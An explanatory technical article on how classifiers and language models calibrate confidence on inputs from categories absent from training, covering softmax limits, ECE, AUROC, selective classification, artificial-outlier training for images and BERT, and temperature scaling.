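# Calibration of language models on inputs from categories absent from training

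## Confidence, accuracy and unseen categories

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. It might sort news stories by subject, customer messages by intent, or photographs by the object in them. For each new input it returns one category and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that a user would like to read as the chance that the answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Researchers mostly measure it on inputs from known categories, which are those in the training data. The right confidence is less obvious for an input from an unseen category, one absent from the training data.

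Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "closed-set assumption" for the usual premise in machine learning that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption fails in real use, where a classifier trained on forty kinds of customer complaint will eventually receive a forty-first. Researchers simulate this by training a classifier on K of a dataset's N categories and testing it on all N. The classifier then has to label the known inputs correctly and flag the rest, a task called open-set recognition. The neighbouring field of out-of-distribution detection is broader and covers any input that differs from the training data in category, style or both.

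### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each known category. The softmax function turns the K scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The denominator is the total of the numerators, so the K probabilities always sum to one. The confidence is the largest of them.

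Suppose a classifier is trained on three subjects (sport, politics and finance) and gives an article the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A recipe, which resembles none of the three subjects, might get much lower scores of −6, −7 and −8. Softmax returns the same probabilities for the recipe, because it uses only the differences between scores. Any hint that the low scores may have given that the recipe was out of place is lost.

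Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, trace much of the problem with unseen categories to the requirement that the probabilities of the known categories sum to one. In their examples, networks that sort photographs label a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark". They found that only a small fraction of such inputs get a low probability for every known category, so a probability threshold would catch few of them. Adding an "other" category helps with unwanted inputs that the developer can foresee and collect, but nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up. Their method instead allows the probabilities of the known categories to sum to less than one.

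Networks can assign very high confidence to meaningless input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 91%. They point to the exponential in the softmax formula, which grows so fast that a small lead in one score becomes a large lead in probability, so the output is rarely a flat distribution.

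### Measuring calibration

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted category, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. Nobody can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite. So Guo and colleagues sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

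$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy lie five percentage points apart on average.

Even on known categories, the confidence of large networks tends not to match their accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on the same 100 categories of images. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, whereas the deep one was more accurate but far too confident. The training objective partly explains this. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence on them, and a network with more capacity can raise it further.

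ECE can understate calibration error because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites earlier work in which binning made the measured error too small, but still uses ECE with 15 bins. The cancelling can be severe when the test set contains unseen categories (see the numbers below).

### The floor at 1/K

A classifier that must choose from a list of known categories has zero accuracy on inputs from unseen ones. To be calibrated on those inputs alone, it would have to report zero confidence. Softmax cannot produce this, because confidence is the largest of K probabilities that sum to one, so it is at least 1/K. The lowest possible confidence is 0.5 with two known categories, 0.25 with four and about 0.067 with fifteen.

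According to Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, a well-calibrated model should assign probability 1/K to each of its K training categories when an input belongs to none of them. They describe this as confidence at the level of a random guess. It is the best that softmax can do, because the highest of K probabilities cannot fall below 1/K. The comparison is slightly generous, though, since a random guess is right one time in K only when the correct category is among the K, and here it never is.

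Suppose a test has 100 inputs, 80 from known categories and 20 from unseen ones, and a classifier has confidence 0.9 on all of them. It gets 72 of the 80 known inputs right, which is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated on those. It gets all 20 unseen inputs wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore 72% while its confidence is 90%, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18 percentage points.

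If confidence on the 20 unseen inputs falls to 1/K and nothing else changes, the known inputs contribute no error and the unseen ones contribute 20/100 × 1/K. This unavoidable error is 10 points for K = 2, 5 points for K = 4 and about 1.3 points for K = 15. Because it is much larger when there are few categories, a reader comparing ECE figures across datasets should look at K first.

In both versions the error equals the share of unseen inputs times the classifier's average confidence on them. Whoever assembles the test set chooses that share, so the ECE on mixed data depends on the mixture as well as the classifier. With 50 known and 50 unseen inputs, the same classifier at confidence 0.9 would have an ECE of 45 points instead of 18.

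A single expected calibration error (ECE) over known and unseen categories can be misleading. Suppose a classifier reports 0.72 confidence on each of 100 inputs, and correctly classifies 72 of the 80 from known categories and none of the 20 from unseen ones. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 72%, so the ECE is zero. But it is 18 points underconfident on the known inputs and 72 points overconfident on the unseen ones, and its confidence doesn't distinguish between them. A single ECE over a mixture is therefore weak evidence about unseen categories unless results are also reported separately for each group.

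The premise that every answer on an unseen category is wrong also relies on clean labels. Dogah studied data in which many people had labelled each item, about 51 per image and 100 per text. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by one constant, fell short of the best fit to the spread of human opinion for both images and text, but by far more for text. A reasonable reader may well place a text from a held-out category in a known one, and a model that does the same is then marked wrong for a defensible answer.

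### Calibration, separation and abstention

Users may want a classifier's confidence to be calibrated on unseen categories, to separate known inputs from unseen ones, or to let the classifier answer only when it is likely to be right. Papers often measure one of these properties and draw conclusions about another.

The usual measure of how well confidence separates known inputs from unseen ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unseen one. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

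Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still rank inputs fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups, and tested it on the other five. Mean confidence on the unseen subjects was 65%, almost ten times the 6.7% minimum for 15 categories, and AUROC was 75%. When they gave typeface characters to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, mean confidence was 92% and AUROC was 85%.

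Kong and colleagues make the point with two imaginary models, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and four inputs:

| Model | Confidence on two known inputs | Confidence on two unseen inputs | AUROC | Thresholds that separate the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.85 | 100% | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| $h_2$ | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.15 | 100% | 0.15 to 0.90 |

Both models rank every known input above every unseen one, so AUROC cannot tell them apart. Only $h_2$ has low confidence on the unseen inputs. In the sentence beneath their table Kong and colleagues swap the two names, which makes $h_1$ the better calibrated model; the labels and figures in the table itself show that they mean $h_2$. (A confidence of 0.10 also presupposes at least ten known categories. With four, $h_2$ could go no lower than 0.25.)

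They conclude that AUROC is the wrong measure of calibration and propose another, which averages detection success over a range of thresholds. With thresholds up to 0.5, $h_1$ scores 0 and $h_2$ scores 0.773. The conclusion is right for anyone who reads confidence as a probability, since a person who sees 0.85 beside a wrong answer has been misled. It applies less to an engineer who only needs a filter, who could look at confidences on known data, set the threshold just below 0.90, and reject both unseen inputs with either model. The drawback of $h_1$ in that use is its thin margin, because a slight change in the data would push some inputs across the threshold.

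Abstention has its own theory, selective classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier $f$ with a selection function $g$, which equals 1 when the confidence reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Where $g(x) = 1$ the system answers, and where $g(x) = 0$ it returns "don't know". Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

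$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A higher threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. One can maximize coverage under a cap on risk, or minimize risk while keeping a minimum coverage; *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as separate problems. Neither problem requires true probabilities, since Geifman and El-Yaniv remark that a coherent ranking is enough.

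In the test of 100 inputs, no threshold is useful if the classifier's confidence is always 0.9, because it either answers everything, with 28% errors, or answers nothing. If its confidence on unseen inputs drops to 0.25, a threshold of 0.5 gives 80% coverage, with 10% errors among the answers. These remaining errors are all on eight known inputs. A system that abstains well would reject those eight too, but AUROC for separating known from unseen inputs counts them as known and improves if their confidence is high.

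The guarantees in this theory do not cover unseen categories. On a standard set of images in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most 1%, with probability 99.9%, while answering about 78% of inputs. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the confidence threshold. Inputs from a new category violate that assumption, and the threshold does not reject the ones that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

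### New categories and new styles

"Out of distribution" covers two situations with different consequences for accuracy. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the category, and background features, which do not. In a background shift, the style or domain changes. For example, book and film reviews use much the same words of praise, but "book" appears in one where "movie" appears in the other. In a semantic shift, the categories change, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers.

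A classifier's confidence should react mainly to the semantic kind. Write $\phi_s$ for the semantic features and $\phi_b$ for the background features, and assume that the two are independent. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(y)$$

By definition, $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every category $y$, so it cancels. An ideal classifier would be just as confident about a film review as about a book review that used the same words of praise.

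The experiments largely support this. Arora, Huang and He took RoBERTa, a language model with broad initial training, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled examples of one task. They compared two signs that a text was unfamiliar: low confidence from the fine-tuned model, and low probability assigned to the text by GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. For the semantic shift, they fine-tuned on the five most frequent categories of a news collection and tested on the other 36. Confidence reached an AUROC of 78.9%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-2's probability. For a background shift from film reviews to business reviews, GPT-2's probability did better, reaching 98.7% compared with 57.5% for confidence.

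Despite the apparently poor 57.5%, the classifier's high confidence on the business reviews was justified, because its accuracy was 94.4% there, against 93.8% on the film reviews. A classifier that lowered its confidence would have been less well calibrated. But a change of style can also reduce accuracy. In the same study, a model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when it was moved between two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on a new style therefore has to be measured, whereas accuracy on a new category is always zero if the model must choose a category it saw in training.

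Detectors can also have the opposite strengths. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) introduces a method based on how a network transforms a text from layer to layer. The method outperformed all those it was compared with on changes of style, but did rather poorly on new categories. A test that takes its unseen texts from a completely different dataset changes both style and category, so a detector may succeed by picking up style alone. Kong and colleagues found held-out categories from the original dataset much harder to detect than text from an unrelated dataset.

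### "Absent from training" in a large language model

The categories absent from a classifier's training are easy to identify if it learned everything from one labelled dataset. They are harder to identify for large language models, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as networks pre-trained on massive and diverse data. Developers often do not disclose what that data contains, so outsiders can rarely show that a topic was missing, and for any ordinary topic the safer guess is that it was included. "Absent from training" can still have a definite meaning, in one of three senses.

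A category absent from the fine-tuning labels may still have appeared in the pre-training data. A model fine-tuned on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects, for example, has probably read about the other five during pre-training but has no output for them. The argument about the floor applies in full, since the classifier's 15 probabilities sum to one, but the model's internal representation of a text may still carry information about the missing subject.

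A category may instead be absent from the permitted answers, as when an experimenter lists options in the prompt and leaves out the correct one. Any option the model picks is then wrong, even if it could answer correctly without the list. The 1/K floor on confidence still applies if the experimenter takes the probabilities of the K options and rescales them to sum to one, because the largest must be at least 1/K. It does not apply if the model writes out its confidence in words or numbers, because the model can then write 0% or reply that none of the options fits.

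Finally, an unseen category can be a kind of question that was absent from the data used to train the model's confidence. Developers can train a model to report how sure it is, using questions with known answers, and then test it on another kind of question. The correct answer is still among those the model can give, so its accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and its confidence should match that accuracy. A model that reported minimal confidence on every unfamiliar question would be well calibrated for unseen categories in the other two senses, but could be badly calibrated in this one.

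## Training on artificial outliers: generated images and perturbed BERT embeddings

A softmax classifier's confidence cannot fall below 1/K, where K is the number of known categories. Ordinary training does not push confidence toward that minimum, because every training example belongs to a known category and the loss falls only when the classifier puts more probability on that category. One remedy is to create artificial outliers, inputs that lie outside the training data, and train the classifier to divide its probability evenly among the known categories when it receives one. Researchers developed this method on images in 2017 and 2018, and Kong and colleagues applied it to text in 2020.

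### Outliers at the edge of the known images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add one term to the usual loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{x})\bigr] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{U}(y) \,\|\, P_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

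The left-hand term is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss on known images. The right-hand term applies only to outliers, drawn from a distribution $P_{\text{out}}$. $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K categories probability 1/K, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight the outliers get.

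With four categories, an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 adds a penalty of about 2.08. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 add only 0.05, and an even split adds nothing.

The loss does not specify where the outliers should come from. Lee and colleagues explored this with a toy problem in two dimensions. The known data form two clusters, one for each category, inside a square that runs from −50 to 50 on both axes. When they drew 100 outliers from the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident around the clusters. When they drew 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the classifier was confident only on the clusters. Everywhere else it gave the two categories about equal probability, even in the outer region, where it had seen no outliers.

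The smaller square has less than a sixth of the area, so the same 100 points cover it far more densely. Outliers beside a cluster also mark where the cluster stops, and the even probabilities the classifier learns there can extend outwards, whereas a distant outlier affects only one remote spot. Lee and colleagues offer this outward spread as an intuition and do not prove it. More points from the large square would presumably also have worked, but an image has thousands of dimensions rather than two, and no feasible number of random images would cover that space.

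Their source of nearby outliers is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a real training image. Ordinarily the generator learns to make images that pass for real ones. Lee and colleagues add the uniformity term to its loss:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\text{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

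The last two terms pull generated images towards the training data, and the KL term pushes them towards images on which the classifier's probabilities are nearly even. Images at the sparse edge of the training data satisfy both. The classifier and the GAN then train in alternation. (Lee and colleagues say that this must converge because each step lowers the objective, but the discriminator's steps raise it, so the argument doesn't hold.)

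For comparison, they also used real images from another dataset as outliers, an approach later developed into a separate method called Outlier Exposure. The table gives AUROC for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with unfamiliar images from three other datasets.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Trained with house numbers as outliers | Trained with generated outliers |
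|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.6% | 99.9% | 66.8% |
| Photographs in 200 other categories (TinyImageNet) | 39.6% | 31.8% | 72.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 40.7% | 34.8% | 75.1% |

After ordinary training all three figures are below chance, so unfamiliar images tended to get higher confidence than familiar ones. Training on house numbers as outliers solved the problem for house numbers but made it slightly worse for the other two datasets. The reverse arrangement worked far better. A classifier of house numbers that trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers reached almost 100% on every unfamiliar dataset, probably because the photographs are varied enough to surround the house numbers, but not the other way round. Generated outliers improved all three rows without depending on a lucky choice of dataset.

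Lee and colleagues also tried giving the CIFAR-10 classifier an eleventh category for outliers, again using house numbers as the examples. AUROC on the other photographs and the scenes fell to about 5%, which they attributed to overfitting. The result supports Bendale and Boult's objection that an "other" category covers only what the developer has collected.

Even after training on generated outliers, the classifier accepted most of the scenes as familiar. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected 39.1% of the scenes, up from 14.0%. Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 images from each outside dataset to tune $\beta$ and other training settings, which a developer facing a truly new kind of input could not do. The outside images all came from other datasets, so they differed from the training images in style as well as category.

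### Outliers that draw high confidence

A generated image on which the classifier's probabilities are already even has a KL penalty close to zero, and so gives the classifier little to correct. The errors that do harm are the images far from the training data that draw a confident answer. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, train the generator to find those. They keep the same terms as Lee and colleagues but have the generator maximize the total instead of minimizing it:

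$$\min_\theta \max_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}[-\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\text{KL}] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D)]$$

This reverses both effects on the generator, which now moves towards images that the classifier labels confidently and towards images that the discriminator can easily tell from real ones. The classifier then trains to assign equal probability to every class on those images, the generator finds others, and the cycle repeats. In practice, Sricharan and Srivastava swap the two arguments of the KL divergence for the generator's step but keep the original order for the classifier's, because the original order corrects the classifier more strongly.

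The two papers generate outliers at opposite ends of the confidence scale. Lee and colleagues train their generator to produce inputs that the classifier labels with confidence near 1/K, while Sricharan and Srivastava train theirs to produce inputs that it labels with confidence near 1. Neither method lets the researcher choose a value in between.

On handwritten characters in 47 categories, the boundary method generated images that look like complete characters, while the confident method generated well-defined fragments of characters. Sricharan and Srivastava then tested the classifiers on pictures of clothing. The confident method came close to a classifier trained on the clothing itself as outliers, and clearly beat the boundary method. They also report an average AUROC gain of about 12% over the boundary method with CIFAR-10 as the known data and the same three outside datasets that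 Lee and colleagues used.

The result is evidence against the idea that a model that spreads its probability evenly across categories at the edge of the data will also do so further out without more training. If it did, the generator would find few confident errors there, and correcting them would add little. But the comparison comes from a short paper by the method's inventors, and it again uses only unfamiliar images from other datasets.

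### Perturbed embeddings in BERT

An image generator can learn from a classifier because pixel values are continuous. A slight change to the image slightly changes the classifier's confidence, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the image. Words are discrete, so Kong and colleagues instead perturb embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent words. A perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no readable text, but this doesn't matter if it is used only for training.

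They used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. They fine-tuned it on the first 15 topics of 20 Newsgroups and held out the other five, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done with a simpler classifier. The training set had 7,010 posts, and the test set had 5,833 posts on known topics and 1,699 on unseen ones. On the known topics, BERT was more accurate than an older convolutional network (87.4% versus 83.9%), but its ECE was higher (9.5% versus 4.0%). On the unseen topics, it gave wrong answers with high confidence.

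Kong and colleagues blame overfitting by a very large model with few labelled examples. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the two networks also differ in design and pre-training. More recent evidence supports the idea that overconfidence grows as training continues. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed several models through training, including the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each, ECE on validation data reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally.

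Kong and colleagues add two penalties, or regularizers, to the fine-tuning loss. One uses artificial examples within the region of embedding space where real examples lie, which they call the data manifold. The other uses artificial examples outside it.

For the nearby kind, take a training post $x$ about hockey and pick another post $\tilde{x}$ at random, say about medicine. Let $f$ be BERT's feature extractor and $g$ the layer that turns features into category probabilities. The method looks for a point close to $x$ whose features are as near as possible to those of $\tilde{x}$, and mixes the labels to match:

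$$x' = \underset{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta_{\text{on}}}{\arg\min} \; D\bigl(f(x'), f(\tilde{x})\bigr), \qquad y' = (1 - \delta_y)\, y + \delta_y\, \tilde{y}$$

Under the constraint, no coordinate of the embedding may move by more than $\delta_{\text{on}}$, which Kong and colleagues set to 0.0001. With $\delta_y = 0.1$, the new label is 90% hockey and 10% medicine. Training then penalizes BERT by the KL divergence between this label and its output, which discourages near-certainty about one topic. They describe $D$ as cosine distance, but the formula they print is cosine similarity, which the step would have to maximize.

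For the distant kind, the method starts again from $x$ and moves in the direction that most increases the training loss:

$$x'' = \underset{\|x'' - x\|_\infty = \delta_{\text{off}}}{\arg\max} \; \ell\bigl(g(f(x'')), y\bigr)$$

Here $\delta_{\text{off}}$ is 0.001, ten times as large, and the constraint is an equality, so the point must move the full distance. Kong and colleagues rely on earlier work on images for the claim that this direction leads away from real data. The penalty on $x''$ is the negative entropy of BERT's output. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, so the penalty is smallest when all 15 topics get equal probability. Up to a constant, it equals the KL divergence of Lee and colleagues with the arguments swapped, so both losses are smallest at the same uniform distribution.

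One gradient step from a random starting point was enough for each of the two searches. The full loss is the ordinary loss plus both penalties, each with weight 1.

The size of the larger step, $\delta_{\text{off}}$, matters much as it did in the two-dimensional example. A step that is too small places the artificial outliers among the real posts, which makes BERT underconfident on known topics and raises ECE sharply. If the step is too large, the penalty loses its effect and detection of unseen inputs gets worse.

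### Unseen topics and film reviews

Kong and colleagues measure detection with the score that they propose in place of AUROC. For a threshold $\tau$, they flag every input with confidence below $\tau$ as unseen. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unseen, recall is the share of unseen inputs that they flag, and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the two. The score averages $F_1$ over 50 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5:

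$$\text{NBAUCC}_{0.5} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} F_1(0.01\, i)$$

The cap is 0.5 because a well-calibrated classifier should not need a high threshold to detect an unseen input. The table shows scores multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs. For the film reviews, BERT was trained on all 20 newsgroup topics.

| Training method | ECE on the 15 known topics | Score on the 5 unseen topics | Score on film reviews |
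|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.24 | 2.66 | 21.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42 | 6.62 | 32.64 |
| Entropy penalty on the training posts | 7.16 | 8.78 | 47.00 |
| Interpolation only, step 0.0001 | 4.48 | 5.33 | 43.87 |
| Interpolation only, step 0.01 | 2.77 | 7.94 | 35.80 |
| Artificial outliers only | 6.51 | 6.22 | 55.40 |
| Interpolation and artificial outliers | 3.69 | 9.69 | 63.92 |

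The combined method cut ECE from 9.24 to 3.69 and left accuracy at 87.4%. It also had the best score on both kinds of unseen input. The pattern held on the other two datasets. On scientific articles, the score rose from 23.12 to 35.60 for held-out fields and from 49.84 to 71.13 for news stories. On questions from Yahoo, it rose from 8.35 to 14.94 for held-out topics and from 13.88 to 29.40 for business reviews. (Kong and colleagues print the significance level of their tests as 0.5, presumably a slip for 0.05.)

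The score for the unseen newsgroup topics is still very low, at 9.69, partly because they resemble the known ones. In the dataset's usual alphabetical order, the last five topics are three political groups, one on Christianity and one on religion in general, while the known 15 include a group on atheism. A post about the Gospels shares much of its vocabulary and forum conventions with posts about atheism, so BERT can easily classify it as one of them. A film review shares neither topic nor style with any of the 20 groups.

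The cap of 0.5 on the threshold accounts for much of the rest, because an unseen post that gets confidence 0.6 adds nothing to recall at any allowed threshold. When Kong and colleagues raised the cap to 1, their method's score rose from 9.69 to 23.20, and ordinary BERT's rose from 2.66 to 13.52. Much of the detection therefore happens at thresholds they consider unreasonably high.

A classifier can outscore the best method in the table without separating known posts from unseen ones. If its confidence is barely above 1/15 on every post, every threshold from 0.07 upwards flags all the posts as unseen. Recall is then 100% and precision is 1,699 out of 7,532, or 22.6%, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.37 at 44 of the 50 thresholds. The average over all 50 is about 0.32, or 32 on the table's scale, more than three times the best method's score. On film reviews, such a classifier would score about 29,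 more than ordinary BERT but less than half the combined method's score.

A classifier can therefore improve this score whether it becomes less confident on all inputs or only where it should. The score is meaningful only alongside ECE, which would be very poor for this imaginary classifier. Together, the two columns support a real gain on film reviews. On the unseen topics, they show that BERT became less confident overall, but they are weak evidence that it learned to distinguish new topics from old ones.

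The middle rows also support this. A plain entropy penalty, which discourages confidence on the real training posts and uses no artificial inputs, reached 8.78 on the unseen topics, against 9.69 for the full method. Interpolation alone, which Kong and colleagues designed for the known topics, reached 7.94 with the larger step, against 6.22 for artificial outliers alone. On film reviews, artificial outliers contributed more than interpolation and accounted for most of the improvement. They seem to help mainly with text that is far from the training data.

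Kong and colleagues also tuned the competing methods for the lowest ECE on known topics. A stronger entropy penalty might have improved scores on unseen topics but raised ECE on known ones.

### Temperature scaling on unseen categories

Temperature scaling, the simplest alternative, raised the score on all six unseen sets in Kong and colleagues' table, although they write that it "cannot improve out-of-distribution calibration". The score rose from 2.66 to 6.62 on the unseen newsgroup topics and from 21.65 to 32.64 on film reviews. Only the entropy penalty and their new method did better on the newsgroup topics.

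The formula shows why, with $T$ for the constant that divides every score:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

The developer chooses $T$ after training, using held-out examples from the known categories. If the classifier is overconfident on those examples, the best $T$ is above 1, which lowers confidence on every input unless the classifier already assigns equal probabilities to all categories. This moves confidence on inputs from unseen categories closer to $1/K$, which Kong and colleagues define as good calibration for those inputs. Accuracy stays the same because dividing all the scores by $T$ doesn't change which one is highest.

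Temperature scaling has no way to treat unseen inputs differently. In the example of the news article and the recipe, softmax gave both a confidence of 0.67, and with $T = 2$ both fall to 0.51. The lower confidence is better for the recipe, but it is still the same as the article's. $T$ also depends only on the known data, so if the classifier had been underconfident on those data, $T$ would have been below 1 and confidence on the recipe would have risen.

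With more than two categories, changing the temperature can also change how inputs rank by confidence, which a detector can use. ODIN, which Lee and colleagues included in their tests, uses a temperature of up to 1,000 and slightly alters each image before classifying it. For one CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, it raised AUROC on scenes from 56.3% to 71.9%. Part of this gain comes from altering the images, and ODIN's settings were chosen using validation data that included unfamiliar images, so it uses temperature differently from the method Kong and colleagues tested.

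In the CIFAR-10 tests of Lee and colleagues, temperature scaling also improved calibration on known data more than training with generated outliers did. Ordinary training gave an ECE of 18.45%. Generated outliers lowered it to 14.62%, temperature scaling to 7.07%, and the two together to 6.19%.

Xie and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues for the view that corrections made after training perform poorly when the data shift. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested such a correction on large language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The correction had the lowest ECE on questions like those in the fine-tuning data and on slightly different ones. On four subjects further from that data, training the model to represent uncertainty in its weights did better in computer science, law and health, while the correction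 did better in engineering. The right answer was always among the options, so these tests cover unfamiliar questions but not unseen categories.

### Held-out categories in 2025 and 2026

BERT is now an old and small model, so the figures from Kong and colleagues are mainly of historical interest. The closest repeat on a newer model is in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025), which tests Llama 3 on customers' banking queries. Only a quarter of the query types were known. The prompt listed these types with five examples and told the model to choose one of the types or answer "unknown".

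Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 reached an $F_1$ of 40.60 and an accuracy of 29.60%. Fine-tuning on the known types raised $F_1$ to 44.86 but lowered accuracy to 25.41%. If the test queries were spread evenly over the types, a model that classified every known query correctly and never answered "unknown" would get about the same accuracy. A specialized method on a much smaller language model reached an $F_1$ of 77.75 and an accuracy of 85.81%. The paper attributes Llama 3's weakness to the absence of unknown examples during fine-tuning, which artificial outliers were meant to supply. It measures whether the model can answer "unknown", but not how confident the model is when it fails to.

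The survey by Yang and colleagues describes experiments on the LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on known data could improve detection of inputs from outside that data. It also covers a detector that compares the probabilities the fine-tuned and original models assign to a text. This detector doesn't need the model's answer, so a fine-tuned model could hold useful information about unfamiliar text and still fail to answer "unknown".

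*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) measures confidence more directly. It tested four language models on descriptions of symptoms, such as migraine, that belonged to none of six listed classes. An even split over six classes has an entropy of 2.58 bits, and an even split over two has 1.0 bit. The probabilities computed from the models' own scores had entropies between 1.0 and 2.1 bits. One of the paper's methods reached about 2.5 bits on all four models, so it can produce a nearly even split without retraining on outliers, at least on this one small task.

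Text far from the training data also remains a problem. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (October 2026) fine-tuned sentiment classifiers and tested whether their uncertainty could separate the usual texts from news stories. It reports an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 for its method on this test, and 0.83 to 0.90 for a news classifier that received film reviews. These scores come from disagreement among plausible versions of the model's weights, not from softmax confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested BART, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It found that detectors based on the model's scores accepted a large majority of outside texts when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

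Recent tests vary how far unseen inputs are from the known categories. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) sorts these inputs into four grades: held-out categories from the same broad group as the known ones, held-out categories from other groups, texts from another dataset, and gibberish. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) uses a language model to choose held-out categories that are either similar to or different from the remaining ones. The unseen newsgroup topics and film reviews used by Kong and colleagues represent two distances within this wider range.

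Mistakes in the test itself are also easier to make when categories are close. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a document test on which one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The supposedly unseen category, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored memos as more familiar than the held-back documents of the known categories. For a category to be unseen, its documents have to be removed from the training set as well as its name from the list of labels.

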